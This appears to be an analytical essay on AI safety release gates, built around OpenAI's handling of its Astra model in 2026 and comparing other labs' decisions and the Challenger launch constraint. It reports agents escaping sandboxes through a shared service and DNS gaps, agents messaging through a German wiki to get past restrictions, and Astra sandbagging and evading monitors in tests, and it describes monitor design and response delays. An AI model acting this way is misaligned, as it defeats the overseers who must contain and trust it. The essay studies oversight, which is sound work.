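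*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the public launch had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay or tell how much of it came from each cause. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company still declined to give a date on 1 September. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, which suggests that little other work remained once it had judged the safeguards ready.

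### Rebuilding the research systems

A secure sandbox was not enough to prevent another escape like the one in July. The agents had attacked a shared service that the sandbox allowed them to use, and that service could reach places they could not. Engineers therefore had to change the environment around each workload as well as the sandbox.

OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code and for software that an attacker could take over through malicious model output. It also cut more of the riskier jobs off from the internet and arranged the remaining connections so that breaking one component alone would not open a path outside. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and began building automated attacks to test the new boundaries continuously. For Astra, engineers also encrypted the saved copies of the model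 and restricted who could use them.

A workload could resume only after engineers had moved it to an environment that met its requirements. The pace therefore depended on how many workloads they could move and in what order. For example, if engineers could move five workloads a week, moving 40 would take eight weeks, but a launch that needed only ten of them would wait two weeks if those went first. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That was sensible for research, and it probably also helped the launch, because the tests of whether Astra was safe to release also needed a secure environment.

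Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. It has not said how many people it moved or how many workloads it suspended, so outsiders cannot tell how much research it gave up.

### What the monitoring cost

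In the new monitoring system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they detect a possible problem, they pass it to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. From 7 August, it applied the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

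OpenAI estimated the cost at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, which reinforcement learning requires on a large scale because the model has to attempt each task before it can be rewarded. If 1,000 chips are generating attempts, monitoring needs about 200 more. If the company has no spare chips, it has to divide the original 1,000:

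chips left for the monitored work = 1,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833

For example, if monitoring takes a sixth of the chips, work that would have taken ten weeks takes twelve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said monitoring used a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. The overhead estimate does not apply to other parts of training, such as updating the model after its attempts. OpenAI also said the overhead varied widely between workloads.

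The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detected it, even if everyone followed the rule.

### Who could stop work, and who could restart it

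The 30-minute rule now lets technical staff pause a run over doubts about the model without first persuading an executive. They have no such power over launches, so a finished model can still be approved despite doubts about it.

| Work | Who can stop it | What it needs to restart | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research workloads | Safety, security and research staff responding to an alert, or company leaders | Isolation and monitoring that meet the new rules | OpenAI reviews each workload but has not named the approver |
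| Training runs | The same staff for one run, or company leaders for a wider halt | New security controls and better evidence that the model behaves as intended | OpenAI has not named the approver |
| Public release | The chief executive or a designee, or the board | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | The chief executive or a designee, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |

In its August account of the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Until OpenAI publicly names who can approve a restart, a team that pauses a run cannot show outsiders that this person has considered its reasons. The wider halts went beyond what an alert team could order, so company leaders must have accepted them, whoever proposed them.

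OpenAI also required each Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation, followed by a period of restricted use, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent within the company. In February, OpenAI had decided that its framework did not require safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework did require them for Astra, because of the model's cyber abilities and its "ability to act autonomously".

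### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model meets the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

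On 7 August OpenAI knew only that it could not rule this out, but it applied stricter controls at once, a case of precautionary activation. Over the next three weeks its testers gathered stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, staff built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led test, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

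The rating meant that OpenAI had to protect against criminals using Astra to attack important systems, and against Astra attacking one itself while pursuing a task, as the agents in July had done. The second danger existed before any customer had access, which is why a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

### The release tests

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on misuse and on obedience to restrictions. It ran most of these tests without the public product's filters and monitors to measure the model's own behaviour.

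| Test | Conditions | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing jailbreaks that seek help with hacking | Hostile prompts against the model alone | 91.5% refused | 59% refused |
| Attacking decoy targets | The hardest ExploitGym tasks, without cyber safeguards | None of the tests | 56% of the tests |
| Getting round a safety reviewer's refusal | Office tasks, maximum reasoning effort | 0% | 5% |
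| Getting round a warning or access restriction | Mostly low-stakes tasks, maximum reasoning effort | 19% | 64% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | A simulated board, designed to tempt the model | 0% | 52% |

Attacker models wrote the hostile prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, with instructions to defeat GPT models. OpenAI intended the prompts to work on earlier GPT models, so Sol's refusal scores were likely to be poor. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training material, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the hacking requests, so the filters around the model mattered.

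The decoy test was OpenAI's most direct attempt to learn from what happened in July. For the hardest ExploitGym tasks, engineers planted a second piece of hidden data in the systems around the test. An agent that took it would be attacking something outside its assignment. Astra never tried to take the data, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks honestly. According to the system card, Sol's rate of substantial attacks was 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys like these, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks.

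A score of zero doesn't rule out the behaviour. A model that attacks a decoy 1% of the time would still score zero on 300 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The choice of tests matters more, because OpenAI planted decoys in only two services and Astra may have recognised some tests as tests. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits.

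In a broader test, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

The most worrying result was that OpenAI's monitoring system, for which it had used so much computing, was less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported these findings prominently and argued that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place, which is a fair reason to release it despite the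 less reliable monitoring.

These scores show that Astra was safer than Sol in the ways tested. They are weaker evidence that Astra was safe enough, because it was also much more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* compares the two models but gives no score that Astra had to reach.

### What the public got

Most users had access to Astra from 3 September, but not to its most advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI first gave those to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect important infrastructure. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version of the model that refused a wider range of requests.

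OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every customer task in which Astra uses tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. In the API, the task ends. The company warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt harmless work, even work unrelated to security, and that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

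These limits had a commercial cost. According to Forlini, OpenAI regarded sales to security teams as a critical source of revenue, but it was withholding the features those customers most wanted. As with Fable 5, a cautious filter let the company launch sooner.

### The September escape and the November rules

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the launch, another model escaped containment. The internal research model was supposed to be offline, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to query an outside chatbot about a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and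 a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

The monitors had worked, unlike in July, but the response was far slower than the August rule seemed to require. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August because it considered its new requirements in place, but the escape shows that at least one boundary and one shutdown mechanism were less dependable than it had assumed. The escape involved a different model in a different environment from the public version of Astra, so it doesn't show that the public version was unsafe.

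OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the run in which the escape had occurred and planned a new one with better alignment. Meanwhile teams of AI agents attacked the rebuilt environment and found previously unknown flaws, which engineers fixed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* pointed out that research models can be riskier than released ones because they may not have finished their safety training.

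Product work continued during this second pause. On 29 September, two days before training resumed, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A company can therefore halt research for safety reasons and keep releasing products based on a model it has already approved.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for research, internal use and release to customers. During research, models stay in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, staff test a model's alignment and monitor it closely. For customer release, the company adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that, in the research stage, training takes place offline, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and model output ends within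 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The 35-second limit addresses the failure in September, when roughly 168 minutes passed from the start of the problem to the manual stop (15 + 3 + 150). If an automatic order had followed the alert and taken 35 seconds to work, the total would have been about 16 minutes, nearly all of it detection time, which the limit does not shorten.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

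The Hugging Face incident is the best explanation for the first suspension because of the timing. OpenAI stopped the risky research workloads immediately afterwards, more than two weeks before it said that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had continued the work in May, when a team saw similar behaviour but nobody outside the company was hurt. On 18 August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It may have meant that it had already planned some of them. The spokesperson later said that everything paused after Hugging Face, which fits the dates better.

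Forlini called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, though the company had taken a smaller step before. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had temporarily suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks, after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

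The framework explains more of what happened after 7 August. Once testers could not rule out a Critical rating, executives would have had to dispute the finding or ignore a published rule to continue as before. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the framework requires the company to slow or stop when it cannot protect a system well enough. California's SB 53 also gave the company a legal reason to follow its published rules.

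Staff departures may have made executives more willing to wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several people who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had worked on gpt-oss. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that researchers inside OpenAI were seriously concerned. If executives feared losing people they could not easily replace, engineers had influence beyond what any policy gave them. But none of these reports establishes why those people left or connects a departure to a particular decision.

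There is little sign that the government caused the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, and companies still had basic questions about how federal review would work. However, the treatment of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 gave OpenAI a reason to tell officials early. Politicians were also applying pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentioned efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI would have wanted to avoid a second break-in under these conditions.

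OpenAI was also preparing for an expected share offering. A visible pause could reassure investors and regulators after an embarrassing incident, but lost weeks of research and a restricted product could make the company look weaker. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, and days before OpenAI's August announcement it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI was giving up time while its main rival continued. The share offering may have affected how OpenAI described the pause, but it does not explain well why OpenAI suspended workloads one by one.

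Another possible explanation for the delay is a shortage of computers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra after the launch was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This shows that the company was short of capacity in September, but not that a shortage had held up the launch in August. The new monitoring also made any shortage worse.

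The incident probably started the delay and the Critical rating prolonged it. Engineers then determined much of its length, because workloads could not resume until they had moved them and a launch needed protections they were still building. They had more influence than in the GPT-5.6 case, where another party was holding up the release. The timing was also unusually favourable to them, because executives had just seen their own systems taken over and had little to gain from arguing that the old protections were good enough.

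### OpenAI as its own judge

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Two weeks later, it judged Astra ready under the existing version. The changes it had made public by then were stricter, including wider monitoring and the test before internal use, so there is no sign that it lowered the standard to let Astra through. Still, OpenAI was setting the rule, revising it and deciding whether its own product passed.

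The board's Safety and Security Committee was the main check on that decision inside OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit showed early signs of overseeing the company less than the restructuring agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access it needed. The campaign conceded that much of the relevant information is private.

The three investigators from METR and Redwood who examined OpenAI that summer did not review the launch decision. Their task also excluded the company's planned repairs, so their report could not cover whether the new protections were ready. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices and read unredacted records of the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that, except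 where noted, the deletions hid nothing important to their conclusions. METR acknowledged that, while editing, the investigators had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

OpenAI was still learning about earlier escapes when it approved Astra. In September it acknowledged that its agents had used a German wiki to exchange messages, with some activity dating from June (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That month METR and Redwood reported gaps they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

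## What engineers' influence rests on and how it is bypassed

OpenAI and Anthropic faced unfinished or disputed safeguard work in eight cases between 2024 and 2026. In each case, the company delayed the launch, limited public access to the model, shortened its tests, changed the standard, or decided that the standard did not apply. The last column gives the strongest alternative to the simple explanation that safeguard work held back a release or that executives bypassed it.

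| Case | What was unfinished | Who judged readiness | What gave way | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risk | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Testing, which got about a week | Rehearsals had made a week long enough |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Possibly protection against insiders | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The standard, eight days before launch | Anthropic was settling an old disagreement about a footnote |
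| gpt-oss, 2025 | Tests of what attackers could turn the model into | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from the same group | The date, by about three weeks | Late changes to the model, or competition from Kimi K2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Protection against misalignment in internal use | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from the same group | Classification: OpenAI decided the rule did not cover the model | The rule really was ambiguous |
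| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Protection of model weights against governments | The same two Anthropic officials | The standard, which stopped being a release condition | No company could have met it in time |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | Filters for hacking and biology | Anthropic, without a published pass mark | Access | A shortage of computing power |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Repairs to newly found jailbreaks | OpenAI, while officials ran their own review | Access and the date, by about two weeks | The government's request alone set the date |
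| Astra, 2026 | Secure research systems and monitoring | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Access and the date, by some weeks | Embarrassment after the Hugging Face break-in |

The delays all lasted weeks, but when the missing protection might have taken years, Anthropic changed the standard. Engineers therefore seem to have the most influence over a launch when they can finish the protection soon, even though they have less need to delay the launch in those cases.

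### An order that staff would refuse

Nick Joseph thought a release gate put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that companies routinely plan ahead for commercial deadlines. A gate therefore gives safety work a place in a planning process that companies already use. When Anthropic trained Claude 3, its plans depended on whether the model passed tests for dangerous abilities, which staff had to run partway through training. Joseph helped coordinate the work so that a badly scheduled test would not force training to stop.

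He also explained why he thought executives could not ignore the policy. He said he would refuse an order to train a model in breach of it, and his own team would refuse if he tried to go ahead. Anyone who appealed to more senior people would be refused at each level, and the board had formally adopted the policy. Breaking it would require the cooperation of many people, which an executive could lose by antagonising a few of them.

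Joseph was predicting how people would react to a hypothetical order. His prediction is still plausible for an open breach, but it is less useful when executives change or reinterpret the rule, because staff then have no clear breach to refuse to take part in. Anthropic revised its insider requirement before the May 2025 launch, so nobody had to order an engineer to ignore it. Joseph thought some revisions would be legitimate, for example if a test turned out to be too easy to reveal anything about danger.

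Staff solidarity can also work against a safety decision. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, recalled that OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to keep the company to its mission. When the board acted on its concerns, staff, and perhaps investors and the public, effectively overruled it. Joseph's argument would therefore fail at a company where most employees thought the safeguard was pointless or cared more about the launch.

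### Friction around a public goal

Holden Karnofsky gave a different explanation in February 2026. He thought most of the old policy's force came from common knowledge, meaning that everyone at Anthropic knew the goal and that the leadership supported it, and knew that their colleagues knew this too. If someone's action or neglect endangered the goal, colleagues would object and could take the matter to someone senior. He did not think the policy had made people sacrifice everything else for safety, nor did he want it to.

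According to Joseph, safety teams get help because the company cannot sell the model until they succeed. According to Karnofsky, they get much of that help because it is awkward to obstruct a declared goal, even if missing it would not stop a launch. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different effects from Anthropic's 2026 policy, which kept public goals and removed most of the threat to delay releases. Safeguard work should slow down if Joseph is right, but it might even speed up if Karnofsky is, because staff now have goals they can reach. Karnofsky compared this to a runner who gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

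The early evidence slightly favours Karnofsky, because Anthropic, by its own assessment, met its goal for finding jailbreaks automatically even though missing it would not have blocked a launch. A roadmap goal that needed more staff just before an important launch would be a more informative test. Executives would then have a strong reason to move people to the product, and only the embarrassment of missing the goal would discourage them.

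Karnofsky also described how safety staff can lose influence by asking for too much. People who have to carry out a measure they think is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He wanted companies to seek the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of business pain. This is good advice when engineers can choose between several useful measures, but worse when the only adequate protection is very expensive, because it then lets companies decide how much danger is acceptable based on commercial cost.

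He did not believe that such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra six months later is some evidence against his prediction, but it lasted only weeks and followed a break-in that would have given the company a reason to act even without a framework.

### Expertise, signatures and resignations

Engineers have influence partly because they are hard to replace. Joseph pointed out that a company needs some of its best researchers to help bring out a model's dangerous abilities in tests. In 2024 he considered people and time the main bottlenecks in Anthropic's work, ahead of data and computing power. An executive who disliked a tester's conclusion could order another test, but might have to take researchers away from the next model to run it.

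The right to approve a decision gives more dependable influence than an advisory role, because colleagues cannot go ahead by ignoring an objection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the right to approve releases, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. People who must sign off are also more careful about their evidence, since they may later have to explain why they approved. An executive can still bypass engineers by choosing a more accommodating person for the job.

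Engineers can also threaten to leave. Axios reported that several people left OpenAI before its August slowdown, including Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The risk of losing more people gives a company a reason to slow down, even if nobody makes an explicit threat.

A resignation helps the remaining engineers most if executives fear that more will follow. Jan Leike left OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch, too late to affect it. People who resign also lose their access to evidence and their say in the next decision. If the staff most worried about safety leave first, those who remain may object less, and executives may find later launches easier.

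Executives' public statements can also help engineers. Sam Altman explained the August slowdown by writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". An engineer with a similar worry about a later model can quote this to him. But Altman did not say how to measure either pace, so he can agree with the principle and still reject the engineer's conclusion.

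### What executives still control

Executives set the limits on all these sources of influence. They decide how many people work on a safeguard, when the work starts and how much computing power it gets. They also approve the wording of the standard and, at OpenAI, choose the people who advise on whether a model meets it. An engineer with a decisive technical argument may therefore still lose because the meeting is about a different question, which for GPT-5.3-Codex was whether the rule applied at all.

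Wiblin put a version of this objection to Joseph. He noted that Anthropic's policy used words such as "unlikely", "significant" and "substantial", and that the company decided what they meant. Staff also had discretion over how hard to search for dangerous abilities. With a lot of money at stake, a company could use this freedom to pass its own tests. Wiblin compared the arrangement to a corporation auditing its own accounts.

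Joseph agreed that the policy relied heavily on good faith. He mentioned several checks, including whistleblower protection and an internal team that made sure staff had run the tests properly. He also wanted the rules to become more precise, but warned that precise rules can turn out to be wrong and that a company loses credibility when it has to correct them. He would have welcomed outside auditors, but thought none yet had the necessary expertise and wide trust. He said strict requirements would ultimately need regulation.

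Engineers' influence is strongest at companies whose leaders already want to respect it. A written policy can help such leaders stick to their intentions when a deadline approaches, but it does much less to restrain leaders who want to evade the policy.

Engineers also have less power to delay a release when they finish safeguards on time, as they did for Claude Opus 4. Joseph said that Anthropic aimed to keep testing delays as short as it responsibly could, because a delay has no value in itself. Counting postponed launches would therefore miss some of the most effective safety work.

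### When a short wait survives and a long one does not

An invented example shows how faster engineering can strengthen a gate. A company loses $20 million for each week it delays a launch. If it launches without the safeguards, it has a 10% chance of losing $500 million through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the amount:

0.10 × $500 million = $50 million

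Suppose the safeguards would remove this risk entirely and need three more weeks. Waiting costs $60 million, which is more than the expected loss, so an executive who cares only about the company's money launches now. If the engineers need two weeks, waiting costs $40 million and the same executive waits. The longest delay worth accepting is:

$50 million ÷ $20 million per week = 2.5 weeks

Engineers who save a week shorten the delay they asked for, and the launch then includes safeguards it would otherwise have lacked. Other changes can have a similar or opposite effect.

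| Situation | Cost of waiting | Expected loss avoided | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-week wait | $60 million | $50 million | Launch now |
| Two-week wait | $40 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Three weeks, with a safe limited release that earns $8 million a week | $36 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Three weeks, but a 13% chance of the loss | $60 million | $65 million | Wait |
| Two weeks, but the safeguards remove only half the risk | $40 million | $25 million | Launch now |

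The fourth row shows why people who estimate risk can have influence without the power to block anything. Raising the estimate from 10% to 13% reverses the decision. No test of a new AI model can reliably distinguish those two figures, so an executive who wants to launch has an incentive to argue for the lower one. Karnofsky's complaint about pressure on Anthropic's assessors concerned a similar problem with much more at stake.

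Engineers' influence depends partly on reliable estimates. Engineers who expect to need three weeks may be tempted to promise two, and at first this would work. After two weeks, the company has already lost $40 million and cannot get it back. One more week costs $20 million, still less than the $50 million expected loss, so the executive keeps waiting. But an executive who has seen this happen may add a week to the next estimate, treat an honest two weeks as three, and launch without the safeguards.

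The example also assumes that the chance of a loss is the same whether the safeguards arrive in two weeks or three. This assumption fits an irreversible release, such as published model weights, or an attack likely to come immediately after launch. If the company can add the safeguards later and the risk builds up evenly, a 10% risk over a three-week gap has an expected cost of about $16.7 million a week. Waiting costs $20 million a week, so launching now is cheaper however fast the engineers work. The engineers can then preserve the gate only if they reduce the cost of waiting or show that the danger is greater.

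Most importantly, the calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the same accident would also do $5 billion of damage that the company would not have to pay for. The expected loss to everyone is then 0.10 × $5.5 billion, or $550 million, enough to justify waiting up to 27.5 weeks. An executive who considers only the company's finances would still launch rather than wait three weeks. Joseph called the danger from powerful models "a major externality", an economist's term for a cost that falls on others.

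Legal penalties and liability can make companies bear more of that cost, but a small fine changes little. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is about the cost of eight hours of delay in this example. Wiblin suggested making AI companies strictly liable for significant harm, so that victims could win damages without proving carelessness. He recognised that this would not work for an extreme catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to sue. Joseph declined to judge the proposal because he is not a lawyer.

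The sum omits other things that executives consider, including their consciences. They may fear losing staff or being blamed personally, and a competitor's launch may make each week of delay more damaging than the last. They may also refuse to risk the whole company even when the average result looks good. These considerations can shift the decision either way, but a shorter wait is still an advantage.

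### The shuttle's launch constraint

NASA had a formal release gate for its space shuttle, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how managers bypassed it. The commission examined the shuttle's booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup in case the first failed.

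In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the first ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had eroded the first ring by 0.171 inches and the second by 0.032 inches. A February review had projected at most 0.070 inches of erosion in the first ring and 0.004 inches in the second.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, responded in July by placing a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under a Marshall rule from 1980, a serious open problem constrained launches until staff resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next vehicle. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, and a Marshall committee imposed the constraint. Mulloy also had the authority to waive it, and did so for six flights in a row.

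Mulloy testified that the constraint required him to present the latest evidence before each flight and show that earlier tests and analysis still justified launching. On that reading, nobody had to repair the joint before a launch. Brian Russell of Thiokol understood the term more strictly and thought a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control.

He did have a technical argument for the waivers. Technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and Marshall believed that putty had hidden the faulty ring during a low-pressure test. Marshall therefore raised the test pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, so that the air would blow through the putty and show whether the first ring could seal. But the holes this left in the putty also gave hot gas a path to the rings. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights when the test pressure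 was 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200 pounds. The higher pressure used to support the waivers probably made erosion more common.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, but Marshall did not. In its chapter on the launch decision, the Presidential Commission found that neither the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor Jesse Moore, the senior official above him, knew about the constraint or its waivers. Either of them could have asked why the same problem needed a waiver before every flight.

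The constraint then dropped out of the tracking system. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. Russell wrote a request that gave 17 reasons for closing this one, although his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When the chairman asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Challenger launched five days later without a recorded waiver, and the accident killed all seven people on board.

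The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the Challenger accident began at a field joint, where workers had connected two booster segments at the launch site. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the surprising damage to one joint should have made him doubt his analysis of the other. Still, a constraint on either joint would have grounded the whole shuttle. If NASA had enforced the existing one until engineers had a proven repair, Challenger would probably not have launched that January.

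Marshall's safety staff were poorly placed to insist on this. The Presidential Commission reported that their director worked under the official who oversaw shuttle hardware development. NASA had also reduced safety staff after declaring the shuttle operational, even as flights became more frequent. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and safety work, and another spent a tenth.

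The Challenger case supports several worries about AI release gates. The same person could impose and waive the constraint, his superiors did not hear about it, and each safe return made the next waiver easier to accept. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared treating past safe flights as evidence of safety to Russian roulette. In August 1985, a Thiokol supervisor wrote that some of the lasting fixes would take several years, so managers who wanted to keep flying had a reason to treat exceptions as routine. AI executives have a similar reason to rewrite a standard that they cannot meet soon.

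The comparison has limits. The commission studied this constraint because a disaster followed, so the case cannot show how often repeated waivers cause harm. NASA could also measure the damage after most flights, whereas an AI company may never learn that someone misused its model. AI companies sometimes do better on disclosure. OpenAI published its reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex rule on launch day, so outsiders could object at once, while Marshall's waivers became widely known only after the accident.

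### Evidence from Google, Meta and xAI

All eight AI cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google has more recently limited a release too. On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced Google's new frontier model and said it would be "rolling out soon". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to prevent misuse by hackers. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in a second *Gemini 4 Argon* post, announced that developers, businesses and consumers could use the model.

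The gap lasted 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6. Google gave a safety reason for it, but the dates alone are not enough to tell whether the company was waiting for engineers to improve a filter, for testers to report back or for officials to finish. Google's announcement also came a day after its chief executive and other technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI risks at the White House, when a cautious launch would have suited the company politically. The case shows that limited release has spread beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, but it provides little evidence about how much influence Google's engineers have.

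In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the safety report that usually accompanies such a model. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The safety tests may still have been finished before the launch, because a company can complete tests before it publishes the results.

In July 2026, Google was months behind schedule with Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026). The model had reportedly missed its coding goals, which Pal's *Google's next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* (2026) also noted. Ordinary product problems can therefore hold up a leading model for longer than any of OpenAI's safeguard delays. When a company attributes a delay of two or three weeks to safety,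 an unfinished product is always a realistic alternative explanation.

Google DeepMind has had a written safety framework since May 2024 and was the third leading developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Its engineers can therefore cite a published text, as engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic can, but there is no named official whose approval outsiders could ask about.

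There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. Meta had the highest rate of European delays in GovAI's count, but that count cannot capture cases where a safeguard delayed a model everywhere at once. xAI exempted a coding model from the company's limit on lying, but one case is too little to establish how xAI usually makes these decisions. Neither example rules out that Meta or xAI postponed launches privately.

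The evidence about how influence works is narrower still. Joseph and Karnofsky both worked at Anthropic and supported the kind of policy they described. Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from its own safety reports, leaks, and former employees' accounts. These two companies publish more material that others can check, so their failures and delays are easier to find. A secretive company's public record might look the same whether its engineers had more power or almost none.

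### When AI does the security work

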